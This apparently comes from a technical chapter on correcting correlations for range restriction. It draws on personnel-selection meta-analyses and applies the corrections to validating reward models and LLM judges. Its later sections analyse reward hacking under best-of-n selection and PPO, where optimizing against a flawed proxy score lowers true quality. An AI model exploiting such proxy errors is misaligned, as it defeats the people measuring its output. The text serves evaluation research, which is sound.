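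The chapter's corrections were less accurate on real scores. In the full group, the mathematics part of the SAT correlated at 0.61 with the ACT, but among people with verbal SAT scores above 600 the correlation was 0.49. Case V overcorrected it to 0.69. A simpler formula, which assumes that selection affected the ACT scores only through the mathematics scores, gave 0.57. This was closer to the full-group correlation, but someone with only the selected sample couldn't have known which estimate was better.

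### How the corrections perform on real scores

In *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, Greener and Osburn (1979) found that correction always helped when the population correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, and typically helped between 0.30 and 0.55. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the corrected value was no more accurate than the uncorrected one. Moderate departures from linearity made the correction considerably less accurate, but even substantial differences in error variance across the range had little effect.

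Gross and Fleischman tested the correction under harder conditions. They used the scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets that violated the assumption of linearity, constant error variance, or both, and they selected cases partly or wholly on a second predictor. The corrected correlation was within 14% of the true value when 90% of cases were kept, but some errors reached 37% when only 70% were kept.

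In five of the six data sets, the corrected value was still consistently closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the other, correction nearly always made the estimate worse. Its slope became steeper at high scores while the errors became smaller, and both changes push W above 1. A reward model that distinguishes well among good responses but poorly among weak ones would have the same pattern, so correcting its correlation among good responses would exaggerate its accuracy over the full range.

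Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017) report in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?* that even slight departures from a normal distribution can affect these corrections. They checked whether the formulas could recover the childhood correlations for 1,208 Scottish children tested at age 11, using only the childhood data of the 171 who took part in a follow-up at age 77. Neither the direct nor the indirect corrections recovered them well. The errors also differed between two intelligence tests that correlated at 0.80. Chance may explain part of the mismatch in a sample of 171, but simulated selection from 436 people who had taken 42 ability tests gave similar results.

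Carretta and Ree are more optimistic. They cite a study of 147,288 US Navy test takers in which every corrected correlation was closer to the truth than its uncorrected counterpart, but the corrections became less accurate as selection became more extreme. All this evidence comes from restricted samples, so little is known about how well the formulas work on real extreme groups. A reward model's scores may also depart further from a straight-line relationship than those of an intelligence test.

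### The standard error after correction

Correction also magnifies sampling error. Suppose a team labels 200 responses from the top tenth by proxy score and finds a correlation of 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.36. Carretta and Ree recommend correcting both ends of the interval. With k = 0.41, the estimate becomes 0.50 and the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.68. A correlation of 0.50 measured in a random sample of 200 would have a narrower interval, from 0.39 to 0.60.

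A confidence interval calculated as if the corrected value of 0.50 were an ordinary correlation from 200 cases would be much too narrow. The corrected value is only about as precise as a correlation from 45 randomly chosen cases.

Correction works much better when the sample comes from both ends, a design called extreme-groups sampling. If the relation is linear and the errors are normal, 200 labels from the top and bottom tenths give a corrected correlation with a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.05 for 200 random labels. Matching that precision with random sampling would take about 560 labels.

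Bobko and Rieck (1980), in *Large sample estimators for standard errors of functions of correlation coefficients*, derived a formula for the standard error of a corrected correlation. Duan and Dunlap (1997) found it the most accurate of the methods they compared by simulation in *The Accuracy of Different Methods for Estimating the Standard Error of Correlations*. When the raw scores are available, *Direct Selection* recommends the bootstrap instead, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. For a reward model, the resampling should draw whole prompts and also redraw the sample used to estimate the target population's spread. None of the resulting confidence intervals accounts for a nonlinear relation.

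### Combining the correction with one for label noise

Many validations need to correct for both selection and unreliable gold labels. The order of the two corrections determines which reliability to use.

For example, in a sample of only the top and bottom tenths of cases by proxy score, the proxy scores and gold labels have a correlation of 0.72. The gold labels have a reliability of 0.64 in the target population and 0.77 in the sample, where true quality varies more.

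| First correction | Second correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Noise, with reliability 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Noise, with reliability 0.77 | Selection | 0.63 |
| Selection | Noise, with reliability 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Noise, with reliability 0.64 | Selection | 0.76 |

Brown and colleagues show that the first two routes are algebraically equivalent. The other two are wrong because they apply a reliability estimated on one range of scores to a different range.

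If the team selected responses by their gold ratings instead, only the first route works, because the usual reliability formula fails within such a sample. Carretta and Ree therefore advise correcting for selection first whenever selection was based on an observed score. They advise correcting for noise first when selection was based on a hidden true score, as in Case IV.

### When to correct and when to collect new labels

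Some psychologists reject these corrections. Carretta and Ree quote a 1976 recommendation that not using them is safest, but argue that correcting is better in almost all instances. The evidence mostly supports Carretta and Ree when selection is moderate and based on a recorded score, and the relation is roughly linear. It doesn't support correcting by habit. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* describes how such corrections came into dispute in hiring research.

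Correction is most useful for a sample chosen by proxy score. Measuring the proxy's spread in the target population requires no gold labels, so a team can score thousands of ordinary responses and calculate k almost exactly. The responses must come from the target population. Carretta and Ree criticize a law school that corrects its figures to the spread of all test takers in the country instead of the spread of its own applicants. For best-of-n selection, the equivalent mistake is to use the spread over all prompts instead of the spread among answers to the same prompt. Under the linear model, the correlation of 0.72 from the outer tenths corresponds to 0.50 over all responses. Among answers to the same prompt, it corresponds to only 0.24 if their spread is 0.44 times the overall spread, as in Landesberg's data.

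When a sample was chosen by gold score, correcting the correlation saves less work than it seems to. Case II requires the spread of gold scores in the target population, and estimating that takes gold labels for a random sample. That sample also gives the correlation directly, without assuming linearity. With 100 random labels and a correlation of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.075, small enough to distinguish 0.50 from 0.72. The correction is still worth calculating for a published figure if the benchmark's paper reports the spread of gold scores in both groups. Readers should then see the original correlation, the corrected one and the value of k together.

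New labels are the better choice if nobody knows how the sample was selected, if the reward model will be used in a range that the sample hardly covers, or if a plot shows a curved relation. A team that already has random samples from the top and bottom tenths can keep them, add one from the middle 80%, and calculate the weighted correlation, which is valid whether the relation is linear or a step.

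## Deciding whether a validity figure carries over to a new setting

A team that can't afford new labels may want to rely on someone else's validation, which used different prompts and a different language model. Employers face the same choice when they consider a hiring test that has worked elsewhere. Validity generalization is the claim that a test's validity carries over between settings once researchers remove the effects of statistical artifacts, such as small samples and restricted ranges.

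### Why validities differ between workplaces

Personnel psychologists long believed that every employer had to validate a test locally, because the same test could predict job performance well in one company and hardly at all in the next. In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation came from three artifacts.

Sampling error is usually the largest source of variation between validity studies. The standard error of a correlation r in a sample of n people is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). The US Employment Service ran 515 early studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), with an average of 75 people each and a mean correlation of 0.25 with job performance. If the true correlation had been 0.25 in every workplace, the standard error would have been 0.11, and 95% of the observed correlations would have fallen between 0.04 and 0.46. An employer comparing two such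 studies could easily mistake chance for a real difference between jobs.

The other two artifacts are unreliable performance ratings and range restriction. Supervisors' ratings have an average reliability of about 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones, so a correlation of 0.40 with true performance would appear as 0.31 in simple jobs and 0.28 in complex ones. Range restriction varies too, since some companies hire a tenth of their applicants by test score and others hire almost everybody.

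Schmidt and Hunter's method subtracts the variance that these artifacts would produce from the variance of the observed correlations. The less variance remains, the better the average validity should predict the validity in a new workplace. For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, the current estimate of mean validity is 0.42, but *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* reports a remaining standard deviation of 0.19. About 80% of settings should therefore have a validity between 0.18 and 0.66.

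### One correction for many studies

Ideally, researchers would correct each study's validity using that study's own reliability and k, the standard deviation of test scores in the sample divided by the standard deviation among applicants. Few studies report both, so researchers who combine many studies collect the values that some do report into an artifact distribution. They use its mean to correct the average validity of all the studies, and its variance to estimate how much of the variation between studies comes from differences in reliability and k.

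Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary of hiring methods used Hunter's earlier analysis of the GATB. In jobs of medium complexity, the mean observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction with a k of 0.67 raised it to 0.51.

The method works if the studies that report an artifact resemble a random draw from all the studies. Some researchers lacked even that much data. One meta-analysis of job knowledge tests used a distribution that other researchers had made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Others calculated k from the share of applicants hired, as if employers had selected only on the test. This can make k too low. A group of 174 American colleges offered places to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a k of 0.65 if they had selected only on the SAT, but the measured k was 0.83.

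### Restriction measured in the wrong studies

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, challenge the assumption that the reporting studies are representative. They distinguish two designs. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and researchers measure their performance later, often after the employer has used the scores to hire. In a concurrent study, the test-takers are current employees, usually hired on some other basis.

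Only studies with applicants can supply the applicants' standard deviation, so k typically comes from predictive studies. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, where selection on the test itself has rarely taken place. The test scores then vary less only to the extent that they correlate with whatever the employer did use. If that correlation is r, and k_z is the ratio of standard deviations for the actual basis of hiring, then

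k² = 1 − r²(1 − k_z²)

The table shows the resulting k when scores are normal and the employer hires from the top down.

| Correlation between the test and the basis of hiring | Half hired | 30% hired | 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 (the test itself) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Different hiring methods rarely correlate above 0.50 with each other, so Sackett and colleagues expect k to be close to 0.90 or higher in most concurrent studies. Hunter's k of 0.67 would be right only if employers had selected strictly on something almost identical to the GATB, but none of them had seen the GATB scores.

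Correcting all the studies with the k of the predictive ones can give a much worse estimate than not correcting at all. Suppose a test's validity among applicants is 0.40. A fifth of the studies are predictive, with a k of 0.60, and the rest are concurrent, with a k of 0.95. The selection formula gives a correlation of 0.25 for the predictive studies and 0.38 for the concurrent ones, for a weighted average of 0.36. Correcting this average with a k of 0.60 gives 0.54, while correcting only the predictive studies gives 0.39.

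A European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests had this problem. It corrected its mean validity from 0.29 to 0.62 using an average k of 0.62, but 78% of its studies were concurrent. It also inferred about half of its k values from hiring rates.

### The old and revised validities

Sackett and colleagues kept a range correction only where they trusted the evidence for it. They left concurrent studies uncorrected because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

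| Hiring method | Observed, 1998 data | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Also corrected for range | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The revised estimates also draw on other data. The revised estimate for structured interviews is above 0.37 because a newer meta-analysis had found a mean observed validity of 0.36. Structured interviews now rank first among the methods reviewed, and cognitive ability has fallen to fifth.

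For cognitive ability, dropping the range correction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 decline. Another 0.04 comes from including jobs of every complexity, which lowers the estimate for the older GATB studies from 0.36 to 0.32. Adding newer GATB studies and two European meta-analyses brings the average to 0.31.

### Replies from critics

The dispute is mostly about how much restriction concurrent studies have, and nobody in it rejects the selection formula. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that a correlation of 0.90 between the test and the actual basis of hiring is plausible, and that employers often hire 30% of applicants or fewer. They also argue that the revised analysis underestimates the effect of restriction because it relies on Case IV, the correction for selection on an unrecorded variable.

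In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza, and Le (2023) object to treating all tests alike. They cite average k values of about 0.7 for cognitive ability tests and about 0.9 for personality tests. Where the applicants' spread is unknown, they would take the spread of applicants across the national workforce and reduce it, because the applicants for any one job vary about 10% less. They consider this better than assuming no restriction.

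Employees may also have been selected for cognitive ability without taking a test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers select on education and interviews, which are both related to ability, and that people tend to move into jobs that match their ability. He also objects to comparing Schmidt and Hunter's figure for medium-complexity jobs with a figure for all jobs, since ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues pooled the jobs because the validities for other methods also cover all complexity levels. That makes their ranking of hiring methods fairer, but an employer filling a complex job would still want the figure for complex jobs.

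Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the comparison group. Employment offices used the GATB to advise job seekers on what kind of work to look for, so the target population was close to the entire workforce. They concede that validity may be lower when a single employer chooses among its own applicants. Both figures could therefore be right for different target populations.

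They also question the measure of performance. In one set of studies, ability tests correlated at 0.49 with performance on hands-on work tasks but only at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after correction for unreliability. Random error can't explain this gap, because the correction should already have removed its effect. The two measures seem to capture partly different things, just as human votes and verified correctness do for reward models.

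Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further than the other critics and calls it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all.

### The response and what remains disputed

In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply that they do support correcting concurrent studies when the necessary information is available. They accept that strong range restriction can occur in such studies but consider it uncommon.

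Critics had taken the similar observed validities in predictive and concurrent studies as a sign that range restriction was similar in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, answer that these comparisons often combine predictive studies where employers used the scores with predictive studies where they didn't. A 1984 meta-analysis that separated the two kinds found a mean validity for ability tests of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers hadn't used the scores, and 0.26 in those where they had. This order fits the argument, although the studies also differed in other ways.

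The reply also contains new estimates of k for the GATB. For the newer studies, the researchers applied Hunter's method and allowed for the smaller spread among applicants for a single job. The applicants' standard deviation was then only 6% larger than the employees', so k was 0.94. For the older studies, other researchers had recalculated Hunter's 0.67 from the original technical reports and obtained 0.77. The same allowance raises this to 0.86.

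The older GATB studies have a validity of 0.32 across all jobs before any range correction. Case II, the formula for direct selection, raises this to 0.37 with a k of 0.86 and to 0.45 with Hunter's 0.67. The evidence therefore favors a much smaller correction than Hunter's, but the researchers' own figures don't support omitting the correction. For the newer studies, a k of 0.94 raises the validity only from 0.27 to 0.29.

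The dispute over old data may matter less for current hiring. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.23. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike, which they attribute to rising education. Range corrections based on applicants for the same occupation are now minimal in about 75% of cases, while corrections based on national norms are too large. The growing similarity among applicants would also explain why validity seems to have fallen while jobs have become more complex, a puzzle that Cucina and Hayes raise.

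Psychologists still disagree about how strongly employers had already selected the people in concurrent studies, which population to use for the applicants' spread of scores, and whether to correct validity estimates when nobody measured that spread. Better corrections also can't resolve every conflict between estimates. Two meta-analyses of integrity tests, each covering about 7,000 applicants in predictive studies, led to validity estimates of 0.44 and 0.18. Later researchers compared the two closely and couldn't explain the difference.

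### Borrowed corrections for reward models

A correction needs the measured spread of both the sample and the target population, and neither can come from a different kind of study. Suppose a team collects ten published correlations between an LLM judge and human ratings. Only two of the papers report how much quality varied, and both kept only the top and bottom tenths of responses, so k, the ratio of sample spread to population spread, is 1.80. If the team applies this value to all ten studies, it will wrongly lower a correlation of 0.50 from a random sample to 0.31. This would understate the judge's validity, whereas the borrowed correction in hiring overstated the validity of tests.

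The share of responses a benchmark's builders kept isn't enough to calculate k either, unless they selected only on the score in question. As with the colleges, selecting on several criteria changes the spread of each one less than selecting the same share on that criterion alone would.

A reward model's validity figure can also become outdated, as has happened with hiring tests. If newer language models rarely produce bad answers, their responses differ less in quality, and last year's correlation will be too high for them even if the reward model scores each response as accurately as before.

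Schmidt and Hunter's subtraction is useful for a judge that a team has tested on many tasks. Suppose the judge's correlation with human ratings averages 0.50 across 20 tasks of 100 responses each, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.075. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.15² − 0.075²) = 0.13, so on 80% of similar tasks the true correlation should lie between about 0.33 and 0.67. Some of this variation may come from differences in the spread of quality, which the team can remove by measuring k for each task and correcting to a common target population before subtracting. The interval applies only to tasks like the original 20, so if those were all coding problems, it is little guide to how well the judge would do on legal advice.

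### Ten reward models with flipped labels

So far, validity has meant agreement with gold scores on a fixed set of responses. Developers also need to know whether that agreement carries over to the results of optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They reversed a different share of the preference labels in each training set so that the reward models would disagree to varying degrees.

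Each of the ten reward models was used in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured the proxy's pairwise accuracy on the prompts and responses of RewardBench. They then optimized a language model against the proxy and, with identical settings, against the gold standard, and divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold standard.

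For best-of-n selection, this share of the possible gain equals recovery. The researchers also used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty for moving far from the original language model.

| Relation between accuracy and share of possible gain | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

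The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. The value would be 1 if this choice always gave the best result and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. Accuracy was informative, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to different results, especially with PPO.

In best-of-n selection, accuracy predicted results better when the test prompts matched the task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for easy chat prompts and 0.24 for coding prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that the kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation with PPO results, but had less effect on the correlation with best-of-n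 results.

Best-of-n results on ordinary chat correlated more strongly with accuracy on the Chat Hard prompts (0.68) than with accuracy on the ordinary chat prompts (0.53). One possible reason is that almost every reward model does well on easy pairs, so their accuracies differ too little to predict the results well. If so, a benchmark that matches the task can still be too easy to predict a reward model's performance on that task.

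Testing reward models on responses from the language model to be optimized brought no consistent benefit. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses. How highly the gold standard ranked the responses mattered more. But the four language models compared were of similar size, so their responses may have covered a similar range of quality. The result therefore doesn't show that a team can validate a reward model on responses far better or worse than those the model will score.

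When accuracy was still the measure, testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed labeling budget, more responses per prompt helped best-of-n up to a point but did not clearly help PPO.

### When equal accuracy has different consequences

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should imply if the proxy score were simply the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let d be the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score. Selecting responses with a higher proxy score then raises the expected gold score by d points per proxy point. The researchers solved the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but the earlier formula for random pairs gives it directly, because the correlation between the two scores is √d:

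accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

An accuracy of 67% implies that a quarter of each extra proxy point is real, 75% implies half, and 90% implies about nine-tenths. In this model, optimization never lowers the expected gold score, because d is always positive.

Some of the best-of-n results departed from this prediction. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly fell even under strong selection. It fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some with similar accuracy, when the gold standard was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed. The noise must therefore have depended on the kind of response, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

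Real reward models may be even less predictable. Reversing labels at random creates errors that aren't meant to favor any kind of answer, whereas developers' reward models can share a bias toward long answers or elaborate formatting. The ten models also came from the same base model, but Malik and colleagues found that training could go badly wrong when the reward model and the language model had different lineages.

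### Benchmarks compared with actual training

Frick and colleagues avoided some of these limits by training language models with nine existing reward models and having people vote on the results. They examined 12 inexpensive metrics to find out which ones predict those votes.

Seven of the metrics use human votes. They are pairwise accuracy, three correlations with the voters' rankings or win rates, and three measures of whether the reward model is confident when it should be. Frick and colleagues can calculate each of these on seven groups of prompts. The other five metrics use verified correctness on five benchmarks. They are accuracy, how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, and three summaries of how the quality of the chosen answer changes as best-of-n selection chooses from more answers, up to 32.

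This makes 7 × 7 + 5 × 5 = 74 combinations of metric and prompt group, but only nine reward models to test them on. If none of the combinations were related to the training results, about four would still have a correlation beyond ±0.67, the usual threshold for significance with nine cases. The finding that pairwise accuracy predicted the votes best is plausible, but picking the best of the 74 combinations would exaggerate its validity. Even if a team had chosen one combination in advance and found a correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.29 to 0.96.

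Frick and colleagues also report that among top reward models, RewardBench scores now correlate negatively with results after training. If the relation is linear, selecting a narrow range of benchmark scores can weaken a positive correlation but can't reverse it, whereas selecting on both benchmark scores and training results can. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.50 among all reward models, but researchers consider only the top tenth by their sum, because a reward model becomes well known by doing well on either. The correlation among these models would be −0.33. Nobody has shown that this explains the negative result. Chance, or developers tuning their reward models to the benchmark, could also have produced it.

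*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that scores on the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, also correlated negatively with the gains from training. Accuracy on prompts close to the training data predicted those gains better. In tests by Malik and colleagues, however, RewardBench 2 scores closely tracked best-of-16 results. A benchmark figure can therefore carry over to one use of a reward model and fail in another. RewardBench 2 mostly requires picking one response out of four, which closely resembles best-of-n selection, while training also depends on which responses the language model tends to produce and how far apart their rewards are.

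### The range of reward models in each study

All these studies calculate a correlation across reward models, so the correlation depends on how widely those models differ in quality. Wen and colleagues set the differences by choosing how many labels to reverse. Reversing more labels in some training sets would have produced worse reward models and probably a higher correlation between accuracy and results, just as adding terrible responses raises a reward model's correlation with the gold score.

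A developer usually chooses among a few strong candidates, whose benchmark scores vary much less than those in the validation sample. The selection formula roughly estimates how well the benchmark would predict results among these candidates, if the relation is linear and they were chosen by benchmark score.

| Benchmark accuracy compared with | Reported correlation | Half the spread in accuracy | A quarter of the spread |
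|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 results (Malik and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-n results (Wen and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| PPO results (Wen and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The correlation of 0.87 comes from 113 reward models, so sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.82 to 0.91. But a large sample doesn't make the figure apply to a narrower range. If the scores had a quarter of the spread, the correlation would be 0.40, and a difference of a point or two between shortlisted models would be weak evidence of which one works better.

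The number of reward models matters too. Wen and colleagues had 90 combinations, but each reward model appears in 18 of them, so they provide less information than 90 independent tests. A confidence interval should come from resampling the ten reward models rather than the 90 combinations.

Studies of this kind would be easier to apply if they reported the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy and the slope, which is the expected gain in gold score per point of accuracy. If the relation is linear, selecting reward models by accuracy does not change the slope, so a developer can multiply it by the difference in accuracy between two candidates and compare the result with the typical prediction error.

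For the final choice between reward models, a small local test is more informative than a correlation from another study. To compare two candidates for best-of-n selection, the team can run both on the same sets of responses from its own language model. It needs gold labels only for prompts where the candidates choose different responses, because their gains are identical on the rest. If they differ on 30% of prompts and one candidate's choices score 0.5 points higher there on average, its advantage over all prompts is 0.15 points. This estimate requires no assumption about how well the benchmark predicts results, and the team can calculate its uncertainty by resampling prompts. For reinforcement learning, the team can do a short training run with each candidate, then collect gold ratings of the resulting language models' answers to the same prompts.

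## Testing the top of the score range

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both favor the responses with the highest proxy scores, so agreement over the full range of scores is only indirect evidence about what optimization will produce. A team can test the highest-scoring responses directly by labeling them.

### Narrow range or lost slope

A reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with gold scores across all responses has a correlation of only 0.23 within the top tenth by proxy score. It is still useful for selecting among high-scoring responses. If both scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 16 proxy scores is on average 1.77 above the mean. Choosing that response gains an average of 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 in gold score, half the 1.77 that perfect selection would gain.

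The correlation is low only because proxy scores within the top tenth hardly vary. The slope is still 0.5.

A reward model's slope can also flatten near the top, which does reduce the gain from selection. The table compares three reward models that all have a slope of 0.5 up to the 90th percentile of proxy scores but different slopes above it. The average response has a gold score close to zero in all three cases.

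| Slope above the 90th percentile | Correlation in the top tenth | Expected gold score, best of 16 | Expected gold score, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

A team can find out which case applies by comparing the slope of the gold score on the proxy score in the top tenth with the slope over the full range. Comparing correlations would mix the two effects. Estimating the slope in the top tenth takes many labels because the scores there are so close together. Its standard error is about 0.15 with 200 labels, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from zero, but about 0.30 with 50 labels, which is too large.

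Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction in the study that introduced curves of proxy and gold scores under increasing optimization. They use terms from work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains random noise, so selected responses are less good than their proxy scores suggest. If gold scores and noise are both normal, the gold score still rises, as in the calculation by Wen and colleagues. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of the decline in their gold scores.

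For best-of-n, they describe the gold score with the formula

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from the original policy, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines the decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The decline is slow as n grows. If the gold score peaked at n = 64, it would not return to its starting value until n ≈ 890,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

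### Best-of-n as a weighted average over quantiles

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze which part of the score range determines the result of best-of-n. Let u be a response's proxy quantile, the share of responses to the same prompt that score lower, and let Q(u) be the expected gold score at that quantile. A response at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n responses can be the winner, so the expected gold score of the winner is

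V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The weight n·u^(n−1) moves toward the top as n grows.

| n | Winners from the top 10% of scores | Winners from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% |

A fault confined to the top 1% can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of best-of-64 while barely changing ordinary metrics. Suppose 90% of the responses in the top 1% should be correct, but a quirk of the reward model means only 20% are. Best-of-64 selects a response from the top 1% with probability 0.47, so it loses 0.47 × 70 = 33 percentage points of accuracy. But only 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%, so the fault can lower pairwise accuracy by at most two points.

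The formula also shows that the gain from raising n depends mainly on the slope of Q near quantile n/(n + 1), because a new response matters only if it beats the current winner. That quantile is about the 94th percentile for n = 16 and the 98th for n = 64.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction. The response with the highest proxy score has often been scored too high, just as the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the gold score can change as n grows: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues build on this work by proving that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, a larger n can't lower V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same or falls from the start,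 so a team can stop at the first n where another sample no longer raises V(n).

### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose half of the answers are correct, a correct answer gets one extra proxy point, and all answers receive a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score then has a correlation of 0.45 with correctness, whatever the shape of the errors. But the probability that a high-scoring answer is correct varies greatly:

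| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 80% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |

A high score can come from a correct answer or from an incorrect one with an error one point larger. Under a normal distribution, the larger error becomes less and less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises, so the highest scores almost always come from correct answers. A Laplace distribution produces more large errors, and beyond a certain score the extra point always reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so Q levels off. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, an error of ten is almost as likely as an error of nine. An extreme score is then hardly any evidence of correctness, and the result of selecting by score approaches that of choosing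 at random.

Gui and colleagues prove these three outcomes for any bounded gold score, provided the errors don't depend on quality. With half of the answers correct and Student-t errors, they calculate that best-of-n peaks at n = 5 for one degree of freedom, at 11 for three, and at 22 to 24 for five. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has this effect, but a smaller share delays it.

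Choosing the highest-scoring response can become worse than choosing at random if the errors are larger for bad responses. In the example with normal errors, suppose the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers but 1.5 for incorrect ones. An answer that scores 3 has a 60% chance of being correct, but the chance falls to 37% at a score of 4 and below 2% at 6. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, so the most extreme scores come mainly from incorrect answers. With about 27 answers of each kind, the highest-scoring incorrect answer scores about as high as the highest-scoring correct one.

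Real reward models often have this pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In their results for six reward models on three sets of answers, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16.

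Yet average accuracy usually kept rising as n increased. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. One reason is that the difference in spread can be too small to matter at any practical n. In one set of answers to mathematics problems, this reward model's scores had a variance of 19 for correct answers and 20 for incorrect ones. If the scores were normally distributed, the best incorrect answer would match the best correct one only at scores that no realistic sample would reach.

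The rising average also concealed problems on which selection lowered accuracy. Among the cases that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range of n. They chose these cases because accuracy declined, so some fall was certain, but a team that looks only at the average curve would miss them.

### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues first tested their predictions on 162 simulated combinations of gold distribution, error type and correlation. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 responses. Their main analysis covers the 54 combinations with evenly distributed gold scores. The gold score clearly peaked and then fell in 24 of them, all of which had Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. It never did so with normal or Laplace errors.

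A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the fall after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the gold score. So even a correlation of 0.95, measured on unselected cases, doesn't guarantee that best-of-512 is better than best-of-32.

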